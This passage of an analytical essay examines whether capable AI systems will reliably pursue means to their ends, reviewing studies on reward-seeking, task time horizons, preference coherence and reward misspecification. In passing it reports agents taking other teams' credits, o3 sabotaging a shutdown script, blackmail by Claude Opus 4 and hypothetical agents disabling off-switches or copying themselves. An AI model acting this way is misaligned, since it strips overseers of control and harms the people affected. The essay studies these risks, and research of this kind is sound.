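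More varied training may favour general strategies. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when training will favour reward-seeking reasoning, in which an AI system thinks about what will earn reward, over behaviour that earns reward without such thought. It hypothesises that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's framework similarly predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments.

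For example, suppose that a general strategy of working out what a task rewards starts out 100 times rarer than a habit suited to one kind of task. The two work equally well, and each round of training multiplies the relative frequency of whatever worked by 4/3. After 20 rounds on one kind of task, the habit is still 100 times more common, because training has reinforced both equally. But if the 20 rounds cover 20 kinds of task, each with its own such habit, training reinforces each habit once and the general strategy 20 times. The general strategy is then more than twice as common as any one of the habits.

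Developers already train models on very varied tasks. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, puts the number of environments at about a million and reports that, on balance, reinforcement learning now uses more computing power than the initial training on text. For one model, Beam, developers ran the initial training on 6,144 chips for under four weeks, then reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for four weeks, during which the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks.

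Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for the predicted effect in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took four versions of o3 from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They then used synthetic documents to train each version to believe that its grader wanted one thing and another authority, such as its users, wanted something else. The later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted.

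This is some evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens means-ends behaviour, because a new belief about what would earn reward changed what the models did. But the later versions may have had a stronger goal of earning reward, rather than being more reliable at pursuing their goals. A perfectly rational model with no goals concerning its grader would not have changed its behaviour. The effect may also not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. The two models differ in many ways, so the failed replication doesn't show what produced the effect in o3.

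### What buyers want

The second premise of Carlsmith's argument for existential risk is that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy systems that are highly capable, plan in pursuit of objectives, and understand how power would help them. He illustrates planning with a trip to New York, for which you buy a flight, double-check when it leaves, and wake up early to pack. An AI assistant that bought the ticket but did not check the departure time would not be much use, even if it could explain why checking mattered. Customers who pay for finished work pay partly for the reliability that premise 4 describes.

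Carlsmith also considers reasons other than usefulness why developers might build systems that plan. The available techniques might favour such systems, or planning might emerge as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated. In either case, developers could unintentionally build agents that reliably take means to ends.

But buyers don't want an agent that will use every effective means. A company that asks an agent to keep its cloud services running doesn't want it to take another team's credits, as some agents did in *Instrumental Choices*. Commercial pressure should therefore make agents better at taking the means to their ends, but also give them competing ends, such as obeying company policy. Under premise 5, those competing ends can outweigh the reason to take a harmful means.

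The two pressures may not be equally strong, since it is easier to see whether an agent finished a job than how it finished it. Suppose an unauthorised shortcut lets an agent finish 95 jobs in 100 instead of 90, and customers notice the shortcut in only one job. The seller gains five satisfied customers and loses one. Better monitoring or a lawsuit from a customer would change that calculation.

### Longer tasks

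The clearest sign that models are getting better at carrying out plans comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

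Small failure rates add up over long plans, as shown earlier. If a model has the same chance of an uncorrected failure in each hour of work, that chance is 50% for a model with a one-hour horizon but only about 2.5% for one with a 27-hour horizon. Real tasks aren't this uniform, but a model can't finish half of its day-long tasks if it often neglects steps they require.

These failures include mistakes of every kind, such as false beliefs, missing skills and neglect of means the model recognises. The overall failure rate therefore limits how often a model can fail by neglecting a necessary means, in this example to at most 2.5% of hours. Premise 4 looks much more secure for such a model, at least for the steps its task requires.

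That limit doesn't apply to means that are helpful but not necessary. A model might pass a programming test without seeking extra computing power, even if that power would have made success slightly more likely. METR's evaluators also set the task and score the result, so a model with a long horizon is good at pursuing goals that people give it. It might still do nothing to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest, as in the writing competitions.

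Progress is also harder to establish where success is difficult to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's harder tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The article attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

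Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks. But a long campaign to gain political or economic power is more like those tasks than like a programming test, because nobody can check the result within an afternoon and a developer can't run it a million times in training. Reliability in software may therefore be a poor guide to reliability in such a campaign, though it is a better guide to whether an agent could take over a computer it was already working on.

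### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether highly capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being "a hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. To find out, they split a model's errors into a systematic part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. The share of error that comes from variance is called *error-incoherence*.

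Suppose a robot's task is to add 10 ml of milk to each cup. If it always adds 14 ml, its bias² is 16 and its variance is 0, so its error-incoherence is 0%. If it adds 6 ml half the time and 14 ml the other half, its average is 10 ml, so its bias² is 0, its variance is 16 and its error-incoherence is 100%. If it alternates between 12 ml and 16 ml, its bias² is 16 and its variance is 4, so its error-incoherence is 20%.

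Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge and repairs to real software. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took, partly because models reason longer about harder questions. But it was also higher among longer attempts than among shorter attempts at the same question, although the two groups were about equally accurate. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it gave a different answer nearly every time.

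As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest ones was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty.

These results are compatible with METR's. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error that is random, so it can rise while the model becomes more reliable. If one model has a bias² of 30 and a variance of 10, and its successor scores 5 on both, error-incoherence doubles from 25% to 50% even though the random error halves. Premise 4 depends mainly on how often a system fails to take a means, which error-incoherence doesn't measure.

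The exam questions also provide little evidence about means and ends. A model that gives different wrong answers to a difficult chemistry question probably doesn't know the answer, which would be a failure of premise 3, the premise about what an agent believes. A consistent wrong answer doesn't show that the model has the wrong goal either. And an agent with one fixed goal may pursue it in very different ways, like a chess player who always tries to win but chooses a different opening in every game.

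Another experiment comes closer to testing premise 4. Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but their random error fell more slowly than their systematic error. The researchers infer that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to carry out long, coherent sequences of actions. Advanced systems that develop in the same way could have clear ends but pursue them erratically.

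However, the researchers trained these models only to copy the optimiser's individual steps. They never rewarded a model for reaching the lowest point, so it had little chance to learn to recover from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning on long tasks does reward the final result. Hägele and colleagues themselves expect random error to build up unless something corrects it, and they found that averaging several answers helped, since averaging *n* attempts divides the variance by *n*. A larger reasoning budget also made errors slightly less random in every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers think the larger budget may have helped by giving models more opportunity to backtrack and correct themselves.

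They point out that an agent often can't average over repeated attempts at an action, because it can't undo the first one. But a robot could draw up 32 plans for disabling its off switch, compare them, and act once. That would reduce random errors in its planning, though not in its movements.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. Their experiments support this only weakly, because none of the models had a misaligned goal to pursue. The researchers also warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting systematic error could dominate as models become more capable and their other errors shrink.

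### Do better models choose more consistently?

Other researchers have tested whether models' choices satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, used four:

- **Completeness.** The agent can compare any two options.
- **Transitivity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
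- **Independence.** If it prefers A to B, it still does when both become part of a gamble with the same chance of some third outcome.

Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't, across several families and sizes. Tak and colleagues then studied a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. They offered it choices such as a certain $5 or a 10% chance of $100. The gamble is worth $10 on average, and the model nearly always took whichever option was worth more on average, even when it wasn't told to.

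However, when prompts told the model to act afraid, it almost never gambled, and when they told it to act angry, it sometimes gambled at unfavourable odds. Its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly, so a model can remain fairly consistent even when a few words in its prompt change what it chooses.

Ajayi and colleagues also found that reasoning helps, but their results for size are less encouraging. Their test, described earlier, checks whether making an outcome more attractive ever makes a model less likely to choose it. They tried it on three sizes of GPT-5.4:

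| Model | Consistent without reasoning | Consistent with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model was the most consistent in both conditions, and the smallest model with reasoning was more consistent than the largest without it. These results count against a simple rule that bigger models have more coherent preferences, but Mazeika and colleagues had found that larger models' choices fitted a single ranking better. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, may make the smaller model's values more coherent, though they say this needs more research.

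The two studies also asked different kinds of question. A model can calculate that a 10% chance of $100 is worth more on average than $5, so reasoning leads it to the same answer each time. It can't calculate how a better outcome of one kind compares with a fixed outcome of another kind, and its reasoning may produce different arguments each time.

High consistency doesn't require much capability. Andrews describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 model, to divide budgets between two goods at various prices. On a scale where 1 means no detectable contradiction between choices, it averaged over 0.997 in every area tested, better than people had done in similar experiments. Andrews cautions that a richer test, with more goods and more budgets, might have found more contradictions. GPT-3.5's choices were consistent enough to look like those of a utility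 maximiser, but it was poor at acting to achieve goals and far worse than current models at carrying out long tasks.

Training for success can make a model more coherent as a side effect. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to make a model better at forecasting. Its forecasts also became less contradictory, although the training hadn't targeted consistency. This fits the idea that training removes incoherence that interferes with the task, since contradictory forecasts can't all be accurate. Training a model to write software might not remove cyclic preferences about charities, because a model can write excellent software despite having them.

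Andrews proposes that developers could also train for coherence directly, by penalising models in proportion to how far their choices break the axioms. He stresses that this wouldn't determine which objective a model's choices fit, and that the objective could be terrible. Such training also wouldn't establish that the model acts on the objective outside the test. The models Zhou and Ackerman tested ranked outcomes consistently but didn't write better when offered a prize they preferred.

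### Next-word prediction and ideal rationality

Goldstein argues that no amount of training will make a language model ideally rational, because of how it produces answers. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, then outputs the most likely word or picks one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Goldstein assumes that an ideally rational model's probabilities for different sentences would reflect a consistent view of the world, and shows that its answers can still contradict one another.

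Suppose A and B can't both happen, and a model is unsure which of three hypotheses gives their true chances:

| Hypothesis | Model's confidence in it | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If the model always gives the likeliest answer, it will report a 30% chance of A and a 40% chance of B, as in the first hypothesis, but only a 30% chance of "A or B", because the other two hypotheses both give that figure and together have 60% of the weight. A bookmaker can sell the model a $100 bet on A for $30 and a $100 bet on B for $40, and buy from it a $100 bet on "A or B" for $30. The model then loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty would average the hypotheses and report a 21% chance of A, a 25% chance of B, and a 46% chance of "A or B", which is the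 sum of the other two.

Preferences can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the model gives a probability of 40% to the ordering A, B, C, and 20% each to B, C, A, to C, A, B and to C, B, A. Orderings that put A above B have a combined probability of 60%, as do those that put B above C and those that put C above A. A model that gives the most likely answer each time will have cyclic preferences, and a trader can pump it for money, as with the café robot. Goldstein expects larger models to have the same problem, because they will still be uncertain about the next word.

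Goldstein's examples depend on asking each question in a separate conversation. He acknowledges that a model could keep its answers consistent if it can see its earlier ones. He calls the result a context agent, which might have coherent beliefs and desires within a single conversation. That could be enough for the convergence argument, which doesn't require a goal to outlast the task. An agent whose project lasts longer than one conversation would need notes or some other memory to carry its choices from one to the next.

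Reasoning before answering also weakens the argument. A model that writes out the three hypotheses and calculates the average can then assign nearly all its probability to "21%" as the next words. It still outputs the most probable answer, which is now the coherent one.

Goldstein's contrast between choosing the most likely action and choosing the best one is also less sharp after reinforcement learning. He mentions such training but considers it irrelevant, because the model still chooses its words according to their probabilities. But the training changes what makes a word probable. At first, a word is probable because people tend to write it in that position, and reinforcement learning then raises its probability if it has helped to earn reward. Similarly, a chess program that gives each move a probability and picks the most likely one will play well if training has made good moves likely.

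The convergence argument doesn't need ideal rationality. Premise 4 requires only that an agent reliably take worthwhile means, which it can do while holding cyclic preferences about matters that rarely arise. People's preferences may well contain cycles, as Goldstein notes, but people still save money, avoid danger and seek promotion. His result would threaten the argument if the incoherence affected choices that matter for an agent's main task. He considers it an open question how often models choose incoherently, but the growth in METR's time horizons suggests that incoherence doesn't stop them from finishing long tasks.

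Goldstein also suggests that if language models are always vulnerable to money pumps, people might use such pumps to strip a dangerous system of its resources before it did harm. This would work best on a system that considered each trade separately and kept no record. A system capable enough to be dangerous would probably keep accounts, and it would only have to notice its balance falling and stop trading to escape the pump.

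## What violations by current models do to the argument

In the writing competitions, models wrote no better for prizes they ranked high than for prizes they ranked low, which is the clearest apparent failure of instrumental rationality by current models. Whether this weakens the convergence argument depends on why it happened and whether the argument applies to such models.

### Why a preference might have no effect

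Suppose a model consistently ranks saving a thousand people above saving one, but writes equally good essays whether the prize is a thousand lives saved or one. The model may have saving lives as an end but fail to take a means it has identified. The ranking may instead be only a pattern in its answers, with no end behind it. Or saving lives may be one of the model's ends but carry less weight than another, such as doing the same standard of work for every user.

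Each explanation denies a different premise of the numbered argument.

| Explanation | Premise that fails | What would end the reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the end but neglects the means | 4: it reliably takes useful means | Training that makes it more reliable |
| The ranking is not an end | 1: it has an end | A new end, from training or from a user |
| Another end prevails | 5: nothing outweighs the means | A change in its priorities, or a situation where the ends no longer conflict |

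Neglect offers the least lasting reassurance, because a model that neglects useful means is also worse at its paid work, which gives developers a strong reason to train the fault away. Some evidence also suggests that neglect doesn't fully explain the violations. Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote worse when a prize would fund something harmful, even with outright refusals excluded. When the task was to summarize a grant proposal, the entry written for a harmful prize won only about 30% of the comparisons, not counting ties. However, this may be only a trained reaction to the mention of something like bioweapons.

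Zhou and Ackerman lean towards thinking that the rankings are not ends. They suggest that the usual methods of eliciting preferences do not find desires like those that motivate living creatures, so rankings that look misaligned are not necessarily dangerous. They also compared competitions that offered prizes with one that mentioned no prize. Higher-ranked prizes gave no larger advantage over the competition without one, and even the prospect of saving a thousand people did not produce better writing.

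If they are right, a model that ranks lives in some countries above lives in others may never act on that ranking. But this reassures us only about the outcomes in the ranking. The same model may still pursue a goal that a user assigns, as models did when they took shortcuts in office tasks, and later training may give it goals of its own.

A competing end could protect us for longest, but only if it is the right one. If a model's strongest end is to respect human oversight, getting better at taking the means to its ends will make it better at respecting oversight. But if its strongest end is to serve every user equally well, it might disable its off-switch to keep serving them. A model's priorities can also depend on its prompt, as they did in the shutdown experiments.

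Researchers could try to tell these explanations apart by changing the competition. If the model is neglecting a means, reminding it just before it writes that a better essay would save more lives might improve its essay. If it is holding back in order to treat users equally, telling it that the sponsor is happy for it to favour causes it likes might help. Neither change should help if the ranking is not an end. The permission would have to avoid sounding like a request for extra effort, because such requests improve the writing whatever the prize.

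### Putting means-end skill into the definition

Defenders of the convergence argument can reply that it concerns far more capable systems, so these results don't count against it. One version of this reply relies on the definition of "superintelligent". Bostrom already counts skill at means-ends reasoning as part of intelligence. If we go slightly further and count a system as superintelligent only if it reliably uses that skill, then every superintelligent system satisfies premise 4 by definition. A robot that recognises a worthwhile means but often ignores it would not count as superintelligent.

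Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, reaches a similar result from the definition of "goal". He argues that a superintelligence could not revise its goals and then fail to act on them, because an AI system's goals are whatever it acts to achieve. On this definition, a model that ranks an outcome highly but does nothing to bring it about does not have that outcome as a goal, so its inaction is a failure of premise 1 rather than premise 4.

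Both definitions are legitimate, but neither determines what developers will build. A system could outperform every human expert in medicine, engineering and politics, yet do nothing to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest unless someone asks. If "superintelligent" includes acting reliably on one's own ends, this system may not be superintelligent, and the argument may not cover the most capable system in the world. If the word refers only to performance, the system is superintelligent, but premise 4 is in doubt again.

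A defender of the argument therefore has to use one meaning throughout. Rising scores on tests of medicine and engineering are evidence that developers will build systems with superhuman performance, but much weaker evidence that those systems will pursue goals of their own.

### General and instrumental intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual case for AI risk depends on using "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct the case from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think each premise is true of a different kind of intelligence. To escape human control, a system would need general intelligence, which people have and which includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise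 them. But the second premise holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal.

They also argue that the argument still fails if "intelligence" means the same thing in both premises. If both premises are about general intelligence, a superintelligence could question a foolish goal and drop it, as people do. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide that enjoying the game together matters more than winning. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the system might resemble existing Go programs, which play better than any person but never consider anything beyond the board.

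To become dangerous, a Go program would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system capable of these thoughts could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no principled way to separate the thoughts it could have from those it could not.

Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether other things matter more than Go, but its only standard for deciding would be winning at Go. Similarly, an agent that wants paperclips and wonders whether to protect ecosystems instead will ask which goal would lead to more paperclips, and the answer is usually the goal it already has.

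Häggström imagines one exception, in which a paperclip maximizer meets a more powerful AI system. The system threatens to destroy every paperclip it comes across unless the maximizer adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and offers to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The maximizer gives up its original goal because doing so produces more paperclips.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies that being able to reason about morality is different from being motivated to act on the conclusions. A superintelligence might write excellent papers on ethics and still want only to make paperclips. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must have some motivation to do it. Dung answers that, on this view, a machine that calls killing wrong and then kills without hesitation was never making a sincere moral judgement,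 but it would still be dangerous.

He adds that reinforcement learning already seems to separate skill from goals, because developers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward they specify. He leaves open whether this will hold for systems that can handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. Learning to handle such tasks may require particular kinds of reward, which would limit the goals these systems could have.

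Häggström concedes that his reply would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then have to act on. He doubts that all of these conditions hold. He also admits that his argument is somewhat circular, because he assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal, such as making paperclips, which is part of what he is trying to defend.

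The two replies seem to answer the charge that the argument equivocates, because being able to question a goal does not by itself give an agent a reason to abandon it. But Häggström's reply relies on a stricter standard of rationality than the instrumental principle. His agent judges its whole future by its present goal, as an expected-utility maximiser would. An agent that satisfies only the instrumental principle is free to drop a goal, as Ronya did when she stopped caring about cake.

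Dung's distinction also affects how we should interpret experiments on language models. If a system can judge that killing is wrong without caring about it, it can also rank one nationality's lives above another's without caring about the ranking. In that case, admirable moral answers and disturbing rankings are both weak evidence of how safe a model is, and we need to know what the model does.

Müller and Cannon warn that highly capable instrumental AI could cause great damage, perhaps even catastrophe, if people design or use it badly. They object only to attributing that danger to general superintelligence. A system that never questions its goal but looks for means well beyond its immediate task would be enough for the convergence argument.

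### Predicting that capability will bring compliance

The other version of the reply is a prediction that systems will neglect means to their ends less as they become more capable, even though a very capable system could in principle still neglect them. The pressures from training and from buyers give some reason to expect this, and researchers can test it by comparing more and less capable models.

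Critics worry that replies of this kind make the argument untestable. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by the founders of the AI company Mechanize, criticises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone. The paper asks for a theory that makes some testable predictions about earlier systems, and calls a theory without any "functionally unfalsifiable". It does not ask for an actual unfriendly superintelligence as proof.

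They apply this test to the claim that AI systems will have alien motives, but it also applies to premise 4. No experiment could refute the definitional version of the reply, because a system that failed would not count as superintelligent. This is harmless if defenders treat the reply as a definition and offer separate evidence that developers will build such systems, but it is a serious fault if they treat the definition as a forecast.

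The predictive version can be tested. If models comply more with instrumental rationality as they become more capable, they should more often take useful steps that nobody has suggested, even in situations unlike those in their training. Any preferences that really are ends should also begin to affect their work. Defenders could still protect the prediction by raising the required level of capability after each disappointing result, so they should name a level in advance. For example, they might predict that a model will work better for prizes it prefers once it can complete projects that take a skilled person a month.

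Someone who dismisses the writing competitions because the models were too weak cannot cite o3's sabotage of a shutdown script as strong evidence about superintelligence unless they can explain why weakness matters in one case and not the other. One possible explanation is that a weak model may fail to act because it is weak, whereas successful sabotage at least shows that the model was capable of it.

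The absence of takeover plots among current models is also weak evidence about what stronger ones would do, because a system that takes sensible means to its ends would not attempt a takeover that was sure to fail. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI systems every day and rarely, if ever, catch them plotting to kill everyone, though they say Yudkowsky and Soares's theory most naturally predicts such plotting. They compare suspicion of friendly models to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies means to poison the office, and they are right that such a suspicion needs a specific reason.

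### How far one result should move us

Some made-up numbers show how evidence can count without counting for much. Suppose someone is 50% confident that future systems will act on their own preferences. They think current models would probably show no effect in a test like the writing competitions either way. They put the chance of a null result at 80% if future systems will act on their preferences and 95% if they will not. After seeing a null result, their confidence should be

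(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.46.

It falls by only about four percentage points, because they expected this result on either view. If preferred prizes had improved the essays, their confidence would have risen to

(0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.80.

This lopsidedness isn't bias, because they gave a null result a probability of 87.5% before the test, and a likely small fall exactly balances an unlikely large rise. Anyone who would have become much more worried after a positive result should therefore become slightly less worried after a negative one.

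Five independent null results with the same probabilities would together reduce the figure from 50% to about 30%. However, experiments on similar models with similar prizes are not independent. If models ignore promises of this kind because they do not believe them, testing another seven models in the same way will add little evidence.

A better test would use a model that already completes long tasks reliably. Researchers would measure its preferences under the same conditions as its work, confirm that it could do better, and check that it believed the prize was real. They might expect a null result 30% of the time if future systems will act on their preferences and 90% of the time if they won't. With those estimates, a null result would lower a 50% credence that future systems will act on their preferences to 25%, and a positive result would raise it to about 88%.

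A trend across several generations of models could be even more informative. If each new model was much better at reaching the goals people assigned it, but prizes it ranked highly still made no difference to its behavior, this would count heavily against the prediction that capability makes models act on their own preferences. A small effect that grew steadily with each generation would support the prediction, even if it was too weak to matter in practice.

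Another revealing case would be a model taking an extra step towards an outcome it preferred when nobody had mentioned that its work could affect that outcome. For example, while booking company travel, it might notice an optional donation scheme and choose flights that sent money to a charity it ranked highly. Its behaviour would be hard to explain as habit if it ignored the scheme both when the money went to a charity it ranked low and when its choice of flights didn't affect the donation.

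These tests would provide little evidence about whether systems will take means to *assigned* goals. Models already do this quite often, so a person could reasonably be 50% confident that future systems will act on their own preferences and 95% confident that they will pursue goals people give them. A long series of null results about preferred prizes would not refute an argument for danger from assigned goals.

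### When training rewards the means

An AI system might also seek power without working out that power would help it, if its training rewarded a means as though it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state model to show how badly this can turn out.

Their example is easy to adapt to the coffee robot. Suppose the robot waits 100 minutes on average for an order, then spends a minute at the coffee machine and another delivering the cup. Its owner values a delivery at 20 points and subtracts 1 point for each minute at the machine. A robot that delivers every order earns 19 points every 102 minutes, or about 0.19 points a minute.

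Now suppose the developers mistakenly reward the robot with 1 point for each minute at the machine, because making coffee is a step towards delivering it. A robot that delivers every order earns 21 points every 102 minutes, or about 0.21 a minute, while one that reaches the machine and never leaves earns 1 point a minute. By the owner's standard, the second robot scores −1 a minute, the worst possible result.

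Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as a mixture of two quantities:

mistaken reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

Here the value of a state is how much reward it tends to lead to, compared with the average, and β is the degree of confusion between value and reward. Even a small fixed amount of confusion provably leads to the worst possible behaviour if the final reward is large enough and the opportunities to earn it are rare enough.

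They also explain how training could introduce the mistake. People often choose things for their expected consequences. Alice may pick vegetables over ice cream because she likes the taste, or because she wants to be healthy even though she dislikes it. A common method of learning rewards from people's choices assumes they judge each option only by the rewards it contains, not by what it leads to. If people compare single steps and do consider the consequences, the method learns each state's value and treats it as a reward.

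Something like this has happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key to complete a level. In an earlier experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, an agent that learned from an estimate of what people wanted climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. The estimate gave some reward for being on the ladder because that usually leads to success.

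The same mistake could in principle lead an AI to seek power for its own sake. Suppose an office agent's trainers approve whenever it secures extra computing time, because this usually helps it finish its work. If training rewards the computing time itself, the agent may keep gathering it even when it has no use for it. This would look like instrumental convergence, but computing time would have become a final goal.

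Staying switched on could become a final goal in another way. Marklund and colleagues imagine people who want an agent to shut down and so approve of steps towards shutdown. If training rewards those steps, the agent may repeat them and avoid the last one, since shutting down would end the rewards. They contrast this with Russell's coffee robot, which stays on so that it can fetch the coffee.

This route needs a weaker version of premise 4 than the convergence argument does. The agent doesn't have to see computing time or survival as a means to any further end, since a habit reinforced by training may be enough. But it still needs the skill to get what it seeks, and the proofs assume that it maximises the mistaken reward. The agent on the ladder is useful evidence because it came from an actual training run, but climbing a ladder is much easier than gaining power over people.

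We can partly distinguish the two routes by testing whether an agent still seeks a resource, such as computing time, when it would not help with the task. The agent should keep seeking the resource if it values it for its own sake, but not if it values it only as a means. The office agents in *Instrumental Choices* almost never took a permitted shortcut that would not help, so they seem to have taken shortcuts more as a means than for their own sake.

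Imitating people could also lead a model to act ambitiously or protect itself. Yudkowsky and Soares cite blackmail by Claude Opus 4, and a made-up scenario in which several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves, as evidence of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is distinctly human, which they find fairly reassuring because it is also rare. But people are often ambitious and self-protective. A model could threaten someone who planned to replace it because characters in its training text do so, without wanting anything that the threat would help it achieve.

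Imitation could explain a threatening email more easily than a successful campaign for power, because the campaign would meet obstacles that no story had described. A model that kept finding ways around those obstacles would be acting as premise 4 predicts, even if it had learned to seek power from fiction.

### Whether unreliable agents are safer

Unreliability protects people against long plans, but the protection is weaker if developers run many copies of the same agent. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time, and cannot correct its mistakes, will complete a 20-step plan only about 1.2% of the time. If 1,000 copies attempted the plan independently, about 12 would succeed.

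The other 988 would fail, many of them probably in visible ways. Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to pass through a long period in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not others, which would give people time to observe and correct problems. They point to the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5, during which OpenAI repeatedly released models, found faults and fixed them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to defeat humanity, and that those methods then have to work the first time on a system strong enough to do so.

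Both could be partly right, depending on which fault developers fix. Suppose an agent tries to copy itself to another machine and fails because it forgets a password. Developers who noticed the attempt could train the agent not to copy itself. But if they noticed only that it forgets passwords, they might fix its memory and leave its goal unchanged, which would make the next version more dangerous.

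Unreliable agents are also worse at avoiding harm. A coffee robot that cares about people's safety has to look round corners before it turns them. If it looks 95% of the time, it will turn about 50 corners in every 1,000 without looking. It hurts people despite its good ends because it neglects the means to them. Such failures resemble the industrial accidents that Hägele and colleagues expect from incoherent systems, and some could be very serious if the agent controlled a power station or a weapon.

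Some safety measures also depend on premise 4. Russell's uncertain robot lets people switch it off only if it acts on what it infers when someone reaches for the switch. If it often fails to act on such inferences, it may keep running. Offers and threats have the same weakness. Häggström's paperclip maximiser gives up its goal when someone offers it enough paperclips, but an agent that doesn't act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest might ignore the offer.
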